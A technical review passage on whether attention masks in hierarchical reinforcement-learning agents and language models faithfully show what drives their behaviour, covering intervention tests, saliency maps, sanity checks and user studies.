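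The penalty can also close the mask entry for a feature that an option should use. "Open the door" needs "holds the key" only to stop when it has started too early. Closing that entry lowers the similarity from 0.67 to 0.41. If training maximized the return minus 4 times the similarity, a simplified version of Chunduru and Precup's objective, this drop would raise the objective by about 1.03. If each step lowers the return by 1, closing the entry would therefore improve the objective as long as it wasted fewer than about 1.03 steps per episode. If the agent rarely starts the option too early, the entry closes, and a person reading the mask would wrongly conclude that the option has no use for knowing whether the agent holds the key.

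Dropping the diversity penalty and keeping only a sparsity penalty would avoid both effects. Training would then encourage each option to mask inputs it doesn't need, without also encouraging it to differ from the others. But two options that serve the same function would learn similar masks, and nothing would prevent option collapse.

A compromise is to train with the penalty, then remove it and continue training to see whether the masks stay apart. Repeating this from several random starting points would also show whether the agent finds the same division each time. The repeats multiply the computation needed for training, and masks may stay apart simply because nothing pushes them back together. Chunduru and Precup did retrain one variant with both penalties switched off after changing the four-room task, but the masks they published come from the variant that kept the penalties.

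## Experiments that alter attention to test it as an explanation

Training can make two options' masks differ without making either mask show which inputs its option uses. To test whether a mask shows this, researchers have to change the mask or the input and see whether the option's behaviour changes. They have mostly run such experiments on language models, where the experiments started a dispute in 2019 about whether attention provides explanations.

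### The dispute over language models

The first papers studied small classifiers that, for example, judge whether a film review is positive. A recurrent network turns each word $t$ into a hidden state $h_t$, a list of numbers that also reflects the other words in the text. The attention layer gives each hidden state a weight $\alpha_t$, and the classifier decides from the weighted average:

$$c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

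In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the common assumption that words with large attention weights are responsible for a model's prediction. They argued that if this is true, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to different predictions.

Jain and Wallace first compared the ranking of words by attention with a ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word. They scored agreement on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement. For tasks with two possible answers, recurrent classifiers averaged between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the task, and simpler classifiers, in which each hidden state depends only on its own word, averaged between 0.65 and 0.81. Some of that higher agreement arises because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights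 fixed while computing gradients, so in the simpler classifiers each word's gradient is its attention weight times other factors.

"Attention is not Explanation" also tested trained classifiers by changing only their attention weights. One test shuffled the weights at random. Another searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was", but the prediction was practically the same. Shuffling that review's weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words strongly indicate the disease and changing the weights did change positive predictions.

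Such results are possible because the classifier receives a weighted average of the hidden states. Suppose two hidden states have the values 1.0 and 0.9 because the network has spread the same information over both. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an average of 0.99, and reversing them gives 0.91, so the classifier receives almost the same number.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed one attention weight by setting it to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. In their main classifiers, which usually attend to ten or fewer sentences, they compared removing the largest weight with removing a random one. Neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. When only one of them did, it was usually the removal of the largest weight, so attention was informative but often had little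 to do with the decision.

They then removed weights one after another until the decision changed. In 10 of 16 classifiers that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking took fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. In classifiers that did not mix information between words before the attention layer, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better.

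Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. If people only want a plausible account, finding another does not make the first one false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for new weights separately for each text, so no single trained classifier had produced all the alternatives.

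They proposed four tests:

1. Fix all the weights to be equal. On two news datasets this barely lowered accuracy, so attention had little to explain there. For diabetes, the F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
2. Retrain with different random seeds to find out how much attention varies anyway. For short film reviews it stayed surprisingly similar. For patients without diabetes it varied so much that very different alternative weights were no longer remarkable.
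3. Impose the trained weights on a simpler classifier that processes each word separately, and check whether they help it.
4. Train a whole second classifier to make the same predictions as the first with different attention.

The fourth test partly supported Jain and Wallace. For long film reviews, the second classifier had an F1 score of 0.906, about the same as the original, although its attention differed by an average of 0.405 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. But Wiegreffe and Pinter found that alternatives were harder to obtain this way than Jain and Wallace's method suggested. Alternative weights also made poor guides for the simpler classifier in most cases, as its F1 scores show:

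| Weights imposed on the simpler classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights trained to be different | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that trained attention captures something meaningful about which words matter, but this doesn't show that the original classifier relied on those words. The guide test may also be flawed, because the original classifier computes its attention weights from the whole text and could encode the answer in them. The simpler classifier trains on these weights, so it could learn to decode the answer, just as Jethani and colleagues' predictors learned to identify a digit from the choice of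 a pixel.

### Where the dispute stands

*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that very different weights may be another valid explanation. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "a waste", attention to either could be reasonable. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, note that equal weights badly hurt machine translation, whereas even random weights hardly affect text classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried Wiegreffe and Pinter's fourth test on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the test did not produce different attention weights. Attention may therefore be easy to replace mainly in tasks that depend little on it.

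Whether attention can be used directly as an explanation is still debated, according to *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025). *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reports, however, that the field has moved from looking at attention to questioning whether it is causally reliable. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, regard attention as a partial signal, useful for forming hypotheses that researchers must then test by intervening in the network.

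A recent intervention gave evidence against attention as an explanation of behaviour. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in language models with at most 3.2 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Average attention on these tokens increased by 16% to 24%. The change had no effect on the behaviour of two models, one showed signs of harm, and in a fourth, OPT, gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

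The words themselves did matter in some models. In OPT, replacing prepositions hurt predictions more than replacing the same number of content words in 16 of 21 comparisons. Dangal and Shakya infer that these words contribute through what the network computes at their positions rather than through how much attention they receive. However, they confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens (words or parts of words), while the tests that showed no effect covered distances of 40 to 90 tokens.

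### What carries over to option masks

The case against attention as an explanation is weaker for a fixed mask on raw features than for these language models. In a recurrent classifier, a weight of 0 on a word doesn't hide the word, because the hidden states of other words contain information about it. An exact zero in a fixed mask blocks the feature's current value.

Masked features also remain separate inputs to the option's network. In the key-and-door grid, the key is at 0.7 and the door at 0.9. The option receives (0.7, 0) when the mask on these two features is (1, 0), and (0, 0.9) when the mask is (0, 1). The network has different weights for the two inputs, so it can respond very differently to the two masks, whereas an attention layer combines everything into one weighted average. Mask entries also don't have to sum to 1, so an option can receive both features in full.

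Jain and Wallace expected attention that makes hard selections to provide better explanations, since the selected inputs are then "by construction responsible for model output". This claim is too strong when the selection depends on the input, because the selection itself can then carry information.

The criticism applies fully to Chunduru and Precup's main Atari masks, because the learned features behind them mix information from across the screen, much as hidden states mix information from across a text.

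Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test has a rough equivalent for options. A plain option-critic is an Attention Option-Critic with every mask entry fixed at 1, and it learned the four-rooms task more slowly than the agent with trained masks. The masks therefore affected learning, but the comparison doesn't show which features an option's actions depend on.

### Changing attention in agents that act

*Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* tests whether forcing an agent to attend to less helps it play new levels. The agents, which have no options, play Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels. One agent uses ordinary attention between regions of the screen, another also has a soft mask over the pixels, and a third has hard masks that switch off individual connections between regions. A training penalty pushes the third agent's share of open paths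 through the network towards a target, usually 5%.

Each agent trained on 200 levels and then played 100 unseen ones. Averaged over ten runs, the agent with enforced masks did better on unseen levels than both other attention agents in all ten games. The paper highlights dodgeball, where an agent mainly needs to watch its surroundings, and maze, where it needs most of the screen. Their average returns were:

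| Agent | Dodgeball, training levels | Dodgeball, unseen levels | Maze, training levels | Maze, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 5.33 | 3.85 | 5.78 | 4.88 |
| Soft mask over pixels | 6.81 | 4.86 | 6.34 | 4.49 |
| Enforced hard masks | 13.24 | 10.95 | 9.77 | 5.41 |

The agent with enforced masks was already far ahead on the training levels, so much of its advantage came from learning those levels better. The paper instead attributes the improvement to better generalization. In dodgeball, the agent with enforced masks kept 83% of its training return on unseen levels, against 72% for the agent with ordinary attention, which suggests better generalization. But in maze it kept only 55%, against 84%.

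Higher returns don't show that the attention pictures are faithful, because the enforced masks change how the agent learns. The paper doesn't test a trained agent by deleting the regions the agent attends to. It only shows pictures from dodgeball and maze in which the agent's attention looks sensible.

*GuidedAttention* (Murooka, Nakajo and colleagues, 2026) lets people correct a robot's attention. The robot learns from demonstrations and does not use options. Its network marks a few points in the camera image, such as the end of a cable and the base of a pole, and computes a feature vector for each. These vectors and the robot's joint positions determine its movements. At the start of a run, a person can click on the correct locations. The system replaces the network's feature vectors with ones computed from the clicks, and a tracking program follows the clicked points from then on.

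In three simulated tasks, the success rates were:

| Robot | Familiar conditions | Objects in new positions | New table pattern | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 83.3% | 55.6% | 45.6% | 34.4% |
| Corrected points | 84.4% | 70.0% | 76.7% | 67.8% |
| Comparison robot without points | 67.8% | 45.6% | 54.4% | 28.9% |

This is good evidence that the robot's actions depend on the points, because the corrections change only the points and success rises sharply. However, this dependence requires a particular kind of training. Murooka and colleagues randomly switch between the network's own vectors and vectors computed from the correct locations during training, so the robot learns to act on both. Without this switching, the robot succeeded in 81.1% of runs under familiar conditions with its own points, but only 25.5% with corrected ones.

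So two robots can mark similar points and perform almost equally well, yet only one responds properly to a correction. The robot without the switching may fail because the network's own vectors contain useful details beyond the location given by a click, or because it has never received vectors made from clicks. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A stricter test would move a point to the wrong object and check whether the robot reaches for that object.

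*ZERITH V2.5*, by Han, Ruby and colleagues (2026), comes closer to comparing what a policy attends to with what its actions depend on, but doesn't separate the two. It describes another robot without options, whose action policy divides its attention between features from a video model, geometric features of the scene, and its own planned actions. Han and colleagues report that the geometric features received 2.35% of the attention in the version with the best kind of video training.

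That share doesn't measure how much the robot depends on geometry, because the network also uses geometry to adjust the video features, and attention to those features counts as attention to video. Han and colleagues also retrained the robot without any geometry. In one comparison, its success rate was 38.64% without geometry, 38.85% with geometry only as a separate input, and 39.63% with geometry used in both ways. Retraining shows whether the robot needs geometry, but not whether a robot trained with geometry uses it.

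They also blocked attention between two cameras. The error in predicting video rose, while the error in predicting actions fell slightly, so the two predictions relied differently on the same attention. But they did this before training the video model and the action policy together, and measured only prediction errors on recorded data, so the result doesn't show whether the finished robot depends on attention between cameras.

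### Changing a feature that the mask excludes

Similar tests could apply directly to option masks, but it is unclear whether anyone has published one. Chunduru and Precup report no deletion or swap test. Omidshafiei and colleagues removed sight or sound from the memory gates of an option-critic agent, but all its options shared the same attention.

A useful test must keep the same option running. Otherwise the policy over options could respond to the change by switching options, and the agent's behaviour would provide little evidence about the first one. The tester can start from recorded states, change one feature, and compare the option's action probabilities before and after. The tester also needs to compare termination probabilities and value estimates separately, because a feature may affect only when the option stops.

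If a feature's entry in a fixed mask is exactly zero, changing the feature should not affect the option. If it does, the code has an error or the feature reaches the option by another route, such as shared memory. If the entry is 0.01, the size of the effect shows whether later weights have scaled the feature back up.

State-dependent masks need two versions of the test, one in which the network recomputes the mask after the change and one in which the tester keeps the old mask. Suppose the mask network copies the door's position into the mask entry for "holds the key" and closes the entry for the door. If the door moves from 0.9 to 0.3, the option's "holds the key" input drops from 0.9 to 0.3 with a recomputed mask but stays at 0.9 with the old one. If behaviour changes only when the network recomputes the mask, then the mask itself carries the door's position to the option.

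### Deleting a feature that the mask favours

If deleting a feature with a high mask value changes the option's actions much more than deleting one with a low value, the mask is a useful guide to what the option uses. A small effect could mean that the option ignores the feature or that another feature provides the same information. Kadem and Zheng describe this problem for attention heads, where removing either of two redundant parts may have little effect but removing both has a large one. The tester should therefore also delete features in pairs.

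Setting a feature to 0 to delete it can mislead. For "holds the key", 0 means that the agent has no key, so "open the door" might sensibly stop. In other cases, 0 may create a state that never occurred in training, and the option may fail for that reason. Bastings and Filippova raise this concern about deletion tests for language models. It is safer to replace the value with one from another state in which the same option was running, and to discard impossible combinations.

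The return over a whole episode is a poor measure here because another option can take over and finish the task. The return may then stay high even though the tested option no longer works.

### Swapping masks between options

Swapping masks between options tests whether the differences between the masks matter. Suppose again that the "open the door" option's preference for moving right is twice the masked door position minus twice the masked agent position. With the agent at 0.2 and the door at 0.9, the option's own ideal mask gives a preference of 1.4, so it moves right. The "fetch the key" mask blocks the door's position and gives −0.4, so the option moves left, away from the door.

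If swapping two options' masks leaves both options' behaviour unchanged, the differences between the masks do not affect what the options do, and a diversity penalty may have created them. If the options exchange behaviours, the mask largely determines what each one does, which is possible when the options share most of their weights.

If both options simply fail after their masks are swapped, the result is harder to interpret. Each option's weights have adapted to the scale of its own mask, so a swap can disrupt the options even when both masks let through the same features. A good control is to keep an option's own mask but rescale its open entries to match the values in the other mask. If that does as much damage as the swap, scale alone could explain the failure.

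### Retraining with new seeds

Retraining from different random weights shows whether the same masks recur. The options have no fixed order, so the tester first has to match them between runs. Four options can be matched in 24 ways, and choosing the match with the most similar masks would make the masks appear more stable than they are. It is better to match options by their actions and then compare the masks.

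If agents learned different masks but earned equally good returns, the task would allow several ways of dividing the work among sub-policies. Each mask could still be faithful to its own agent, as Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of alternative explanations implies, but people shouldn't treat any one of them as a description of the task. Masks that recur across agents would be more informative about the task, unless the penalties alone produce them. Training control agents with the same penalties but randomly assigned rewards could help rule that out.

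Chunduru and Precup ran the four-room experiment with ten seeds, but they also moved the goal between runs, so differences between the masks could come from the seed or from the goal. A proper test would keep the goal fixed and change only the seed.

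## Masks compared with saliency maps

Many saliency methods automate the deletion test by repeating it for every part of the input. A saliency map can therefore be used to check an option's mask. It is also an alternative to the mask, because it needs no special architecture and works on agents that are already trained.

### How saliency methods work

The perturbation method in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* makes two maps for each frame of a game:

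1. Run the network on the frame and record two outputs: the action preferences, which the network later converts into probabilities, and the estimate of future reward.
2. Blur the frame around one spot. If $I$ is the frame, $A$ is a blurred copy of it, and $G$ is a window that is strongest at the spot and fades out around it, the altered frame is
$$I' = (1-G)\odot I + G\odot A$$
3. Run the network on the altered frame and take half the squared change in each output:
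$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi(I)-\pi(I')\rVert^2 \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(I)-V(I')\big)^2$$
4. Repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction, and enlarge the resulting grid of scores to the size of the frame.

If blurring the ball lowers the preference for moving up from 1.4 to 0.6 and leaves the other preferences unchanged, the ball's score is ½ × 0.8² = 0.32. The blur makes the ball's position uncertain but adds little to the image, whereas a grey square would add edges and colours that the network might respond to. Other methods alter the image differently. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares four methods that share this basic procedure, including one that covers patches of the screen and one that applies random masks to it.

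A low score can mislead if the agent has a memory. In Pong, the map for a strong agent highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, even as the ball approached. The paper attributes this to the ball and the opponent moving so predictably that the agent hardly needs to watch them. But the method blurs only the latest frame, so the agent could also have remembered the ball's course from earlier frames. An option with a memory would pose the same problem.

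Gradient methods compute how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input. They need much less computation, since one backward pass through the network covers every pixel. However, the changed input may not correspond to any realistic image.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the $n$ input features, and $v(C)$ is the network's expected output when one knows only the features in the set $C$. Feature $i$ receives

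$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. This amounts to adding the features in every possible order and averaging how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. To fill in the unknown features, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, average the policy's output over the states that the agent is likely to be in, given the known ones.

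Suppose the door is on the right in half of all episodes, the wall is dark in those episodes and no others, and "open the door" moves right with probability 1 in those episodes and 0 in the rest. When the door is on the right, the expected output is 0.5 without knowing either feature and 1 after learning at least one. Each feature's Shapley value is therefore ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.25. This is useful if the option can steer by either feature, since changing only one might have no effect and a perturbation map would then miss both. But the values would be the same if the option's mask had an exact 0 on wall colour. Wall colour would get a positive value because the person doing the calculation can infer the door's position from it, even though it couldn't affect the option, so the mask is better evidence of whether the option can use wall colour.

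Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the output for every subset of features, which means 32 subsets for the grid world and 65,536 for the 16 learned features that Qian and colleagues use for each Atari game. The learned features have no names, so a rule that starts from "feature 13 is above 0.81" is no easier to understand than a high mask value on feature 137 of Chunduru and Precup's Atari network. The results are readable in LunarLander, a landing game with eight named features, where vertical velocity had the largest average Shapley value under all three training algorithms. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that named features are easier to interpret than learned ones. None of their agents has options.

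### One mask and three maps

An option outputs action preferences, a termination probability and an estimated value. The Attention Option-Critic uses one mask for all three, but a saliency method can make a separate map for each.

Suppose "open the door" has its ideal mask, (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), and computes its outputs from the masked features as follows. Its preference for moving right is $2x_4 - 2x_1$, where $x_4$ is the door's position and $x_1$ is the agent's. Its termination probability is $0.9 - 0.8x_3$, where $x_3$ is "holds the key". Its value is $5x_3 - 2(x_4 - x_1)$. The agent is at 0.2, holds the key, and the door is at 0.9. Changing one feature at a time gives these scores, again as half the squared change:

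| Feature and change | Mask | Action map | Termination map | Value map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own position, 0.2 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Key position, any change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds the key, 1 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 12.5 |
| Door position, 0.9 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Wall colour, any change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mask has the same entry for "holds the key" as for the door's position, but the maps show that the door's position affects which actions the option takes, while holding the key affects only when the option stops and its value. Since the Attention Option-Critic usually picks the option with the highest value, the value map also helps explain why the agent starts this option. Scores are comparable only within a column, because a preference, a probability and a value have different units.

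The mask has to let through everything that any of the outputs needs, so the three saliency maps can disagree without the mask being wrong. A designer could train three masks per option, one for each output, but would then have three times as many entries to train and read.

Any of the three maps can also test a mask's exact zeros if it is calculated from the option's real outputs. This condition rules out Shapley values of the kind above. A feature with a high mask entry that scores zero on all three maps in one state may still matter in others, so one should average each map over many states in which the option runs.

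Gradient maps have a simple relation to fixed masks. If $f$ is any of the three outputs and $x_i = m_i s_i$, then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_i} = m_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient with respect to a feature is the mask entry multiplied by how strongly the network responds to the masked feature. The mask and the saliency map would therefore tend to agree somewhat even if the mask entries were random. Including the network's response, which the mask leaves out, removes the rescaling problem, because the gradient contains the product of the mask entry and the weight that follows it.

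With a state-dependent mask there is a second term:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j} = m_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} + \sum_i s_i\,\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial s_j}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The sum is the hidden channel. Suppose again that the mask network copies the door's position into the entry for "holds the key" and sets the door's own entry to 0, and that the option steers by $2x_3 - 2x_1$. The gradient with respect to the door's position is still 2, so a saliency map of the original observation would show the dependence that the mask hides, while a map of the masked observation would miss it. Hard masks have no useful gradient, but perturbation still works on them.

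### Attention beside saliency in agents without options

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) makes the most direct comparison. Its Atari agent has four attention heads. Each head assigns weights summing to 1 across the screen's learned features and passes on the weighted sum, so the agent receives four short summaries instead of the whole image.

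Mott and colleagues computed perturbation maps for a trained agent and laid them over its attention. In their Ms. Pac-Man example, the map for the policy matched one head, and the map for estimated reward matched another head that attended to points further along possible paths. They conclude that saliency "corresponds well" with attention, but they judged this by eye and give no measure of agreement, whereas Jain and Wallace calculated how well attention and gradients agreed in their language classifiers. The match with two different heads is still interesting because a single mask per option would have merged the two heads.

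Mott and colleagues' other tests are more informative. In Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Space Invaders, they set every attention weight below a tenth of the head's maximum to zero and rescaled the rest. The agent's scores stayed broadly similar, so it did not need the faint regions' contribution. This doesn't show that every bright region matters. The features at each location also contain information from the surrounding pixels and earlier frames, so an object in a dark region could still influence the agent through its neighbours. In Seaquest, they also drew an extra fish into the image where and when none normally appears. The agent attended to it, moved towards it and fired, then turned back and fired again when the fish didn't disappear.

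Attention and perturbation maps can also disagree when both are right. In Breakout, the agent fixed its attention on a point in the ball's path, which Mott and colleagues call a trip wire, and moved once the ball crossed it. Before the ball arrives, the point is empty background, so blurring it changes nothing and the perturbation score is zero. The agent still depends on that point staying empty, but detecting this would require adding a ball, and standard saliency methods only remove things.

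*Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* freezes a trained agent's weights and trains a second network to produce a mask that covers as little of the image as possible without changing the agent's actions. The mask therefore explains the agent from outside, like a saliency map, though it has the form of attention. The paper criticizes blur-based maps as coarse because a blur ignores the shapes of objects. It evaluates its masks against other methods by training new policies on the masked images and comparing their returns. These returns measure how much useful information a masked image contains, not agreement with saliency, and a new policy may use that information differently from the agent that the mask is supposed to explain.

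Even a correct mask can appear in the wrong place on the screen. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* traces this to the usual way of drawing attention over learned features, which stretches a small grid of weights over the image. In a common Atari network, the grid is 7 by 7 and the image is 84 by 84, so each weight is drawn as a square of 12 by 12 pixels. But the feature it applies to depends on a region of 36 by 36 pixels. In the top left corner of the image, the drawn square covers only the top left ninth of that region.

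The paper reports such shifts in Mott and colleagues' agent. In Space Invaders, one head's attention to the enemies appeared too far up and to the left, and another's too far down and to the left. The paper's own design, the Interpretable Feature Extractor, computes attention from patches that don't overlap, so each weight belongs to one patch. The resulting masks line up with the objects in the published images. The evidence is again visual, and the paper calls its claim of better interpretability intuitive. A perturbation map could have tested that claim, because the experimenter knows which pixels were blurred.

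All of these agents have a single policy, so the comparisons don't show how well an option's mask would match its three maps. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) comes closer to saliency for separate sub-policies. It splits the reward in Seaquest into two learned parts, estimates the value of each, and computes a gradient map for each estimate. One map concentrated on refilling oxygen, the other on sharks and the places where they tend to appear. This resembles the division Chunduru and Precup described for their two options in the same game, and it required no masks. But the two "sub-policies" are rules one can derive from the value estimates after training. They never control the agent during training and have no termination functions, and the paper again interprets the maps by eye.

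### Testing saliency by changing the game

Agreement with a saliency map is evidence for a mask only if the map itself is right. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that 11 papers had based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

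Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of this kind on agents without options. They used versions of two Atari games in which an experimenter can change the game state itself, and computed gradient, perturbation and object-based saliency maps.

| Game | What the maps suggested | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | The agent aims at gaps in the bricks | Shift or mirror the bricks, in some tests along with the ball and paddle | Saliency at the gap depended on where the gap was |
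| Amidar | The agent uses the displayed score as a guide | Randomize the score, reset it, freeze it or count it down | Rewards fell by differing amounts, but the score's saliency hardly changed |
| Amidar | The agent watches for nearby enemies in order to avoid them | Move enemies closer or further away | Distance had almost no effect on saliency (correlations between −0.06 and 0.04) |

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it on their own. That seems right for the kind of claim they tested, because a claim like "the agent aims at gaps" involves a concept and an intention, and no score for a group of pixels could establish either.

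Their results are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that the output depends on those pixels. In Amidar, tampering with the score did hurt the agent, so the maps had correctly identified something that mattered, but they didn't show how much harm each kind of tampering would do. In Breakout, the map may have been accurate about a network that had learned to respond to bricks in one part of the screen and had not learned to detect gaps in general. People watching the maps concluded that nearby enemies are more salient, but the measured saliency values didn't support this.

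A mask over named features requires less interpretation than a saliency map over pixels. When a tester changes "holds the key" from 1 to 0, the change already has a meaning in the game, so there is less room to speculate about what the input represents. But a high score for that feature still doesn't show that the option "knows" it needs a key.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, respond to this criticism by measuring saliency over whole objects, and testing what it predicts, in agents without options. Their main method passes the output's score backwards through the network, dividing it among the neurons of each layer until it reaches the pixels. They add up the scores for each object, average them over a fixed set of 50 inputs, and repeat the measurement throughout training.

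In Breakout, agents trained with four algorithms all began by shifting their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle. But the DQN and QR-DQN agents, which learn from stored experience, ended with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for the A2C and PPO agents. When Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

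This is good evidence that large differences in saliency can predict what an agent depends on, but it doesn't show that the percentages measure dependence. The A2C and PPO agents had a fifth of their saliency on the bricks, yet they performed no worse when the bricks' colour changed, perhaps because they used the bricks' positions and not their colour.

The second test used a version of Pong with two balls. In one variant only the first ball affected the reward, and in another the agent also earned a reward for hitting the second. Beylier and colleagues gave 20 trained agents per variant 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the balls. The agents most often went for the ball that had received the most attention, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change this. Agents that had never earned a reward from the second ball still gave it some attention and sometimes went after it.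 Gradient and perturbation methods also showed the main attention patterns in Breakout and Pong.

One could apply the same procedure to a hierarchical agent by averaging separately over the states in which each option runs. If two options' profiles and masks both grew apart during training, the profiles would support the masks, since the diversity penalty doesn't directly control the profiles. If only the masks grew apart, the penalty would be the more likely cause.

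### Sanity checks

A saliency map can look sensible without depending on what the network has learned. Even an edge detector, which involves no training, outlines the objects in a picture. To test for this, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, either layer by layer or all at once, and computing the map again. If the map barely changes, the method can't be explaining what the network learned. The gradient explanation of $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, for example, is $(w_1, w_2)$, so it changes with the weights. A second check compares the original map with one from the same network trained on shuffled labels.

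The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods for image classifiers, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produce maps that are largely independent of the model's weights and training data. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, among the methods it tested, those that left the gradients unmodified did respond to random weights.

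Whether Guided Backpropagation passes sanity checks may depend on the images, however. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation and ordinary gradients both highlighted that object and passed the modified checks. When an image contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may produce similar maps because there is nothing else to highlight. Checks on hierarchical agents should therefore use states that contain both the key and the door.

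A map that changes when the model's weights change can still be wrong about which inputs matter, so passing this check is weak evidence that the map is right. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the check to an image classifier with built-in maps, finds that the maps do change with the weights, and takes this to suggest that they show what the model "sees".

A fixed option mask automatically fails part of the check. Replacing all the weights after the mask with random numbers doesn't change the mask, because it is a separate list of numbers. A state-dependent mask would also stay the same for a given observation, unless the randomized layers include the network that computes it. In the randomized network, exact zeros keep their meaning, but high entries no longer indicate anything.

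### Human gaze and user studies

Comparing maps with where people look, or asking people whether the maps help, tests something different. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared human gaze in six Atari games with the perturbation maps of agents that had no options. They recorded the agents' games and used a model trained on expert players' eye-tracking data to predict where a person would look in each frame.

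The average correlation between saliency and predicted gaze was 0.320 for trained agents and 0.170 for untrained networks, whose maps still picked out some eye-catching objects. A map can therefore resemble human attention partly because of the image itself, which is the problem the randomization check tests for. During training, the similarity rose with the game score, and the average correlation between the two was about 0.81.

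Comparing a map with human gaze measures how human-like the agent is, and it measures faithfulness only if the agent really does play like a person. If an agent ignores an approaching enemy, a faithful map will differ from human gaze just when the map is most useful. Guo and colleagues found this pattern in Montezuma's Revenge, where the similarity dropped just before the agent lost a life, but in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest it rose. In one frame the agent attended to the ghost much as a person would, then ran into it. Because an agent can attend to the right things and still act badly, even a faithful mask might not help someone predict what an option will do.

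User studies have produced mixed results on whether saliency maps help people predict an agent's behaviour. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people who saw object saliency maps predicted a Pac-Man agent's behaviour no better than people who saw plain screenshots, although the results varied greatly between trials. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes a display for a strategy game that divides the predicted reward into types, such as damage to enemies and damage to allies, and computes a separate saliency map for each. Saulières reports on a 2020 user study that compared object saliency, divided rewards, both together and a plain display. Participants understood the agent better when the explanation included the divided rewards, though this may have overloaded some of them. Saliency maps and masks both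 show where the important inputs are, but not what the agent expects to gain from them.

Some studies test only whether people can follow the explanation. Qian and colleagues gave 50 participants a decision tree that imitates a Ms. Pac-Man agent and asked which action the tree would choose. A correct answer shows that the participant can read the tree, but not whether the agent decides in the same way. The questions also give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, while the published tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, so the participants may have worked with a different tree.

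The most useful experiments build in a known correct explanation that saliency maps can be checked against. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* added a row of "hint pixels" to the screen that indicated the action an expert agent would most likely choose, and trained some agents to predict the expert's actions from these frames. Control agents received random values in the same pixels. Both kinds of agent played well and appeared to behave the same way, but their saliency maps were clearly different in all three games.

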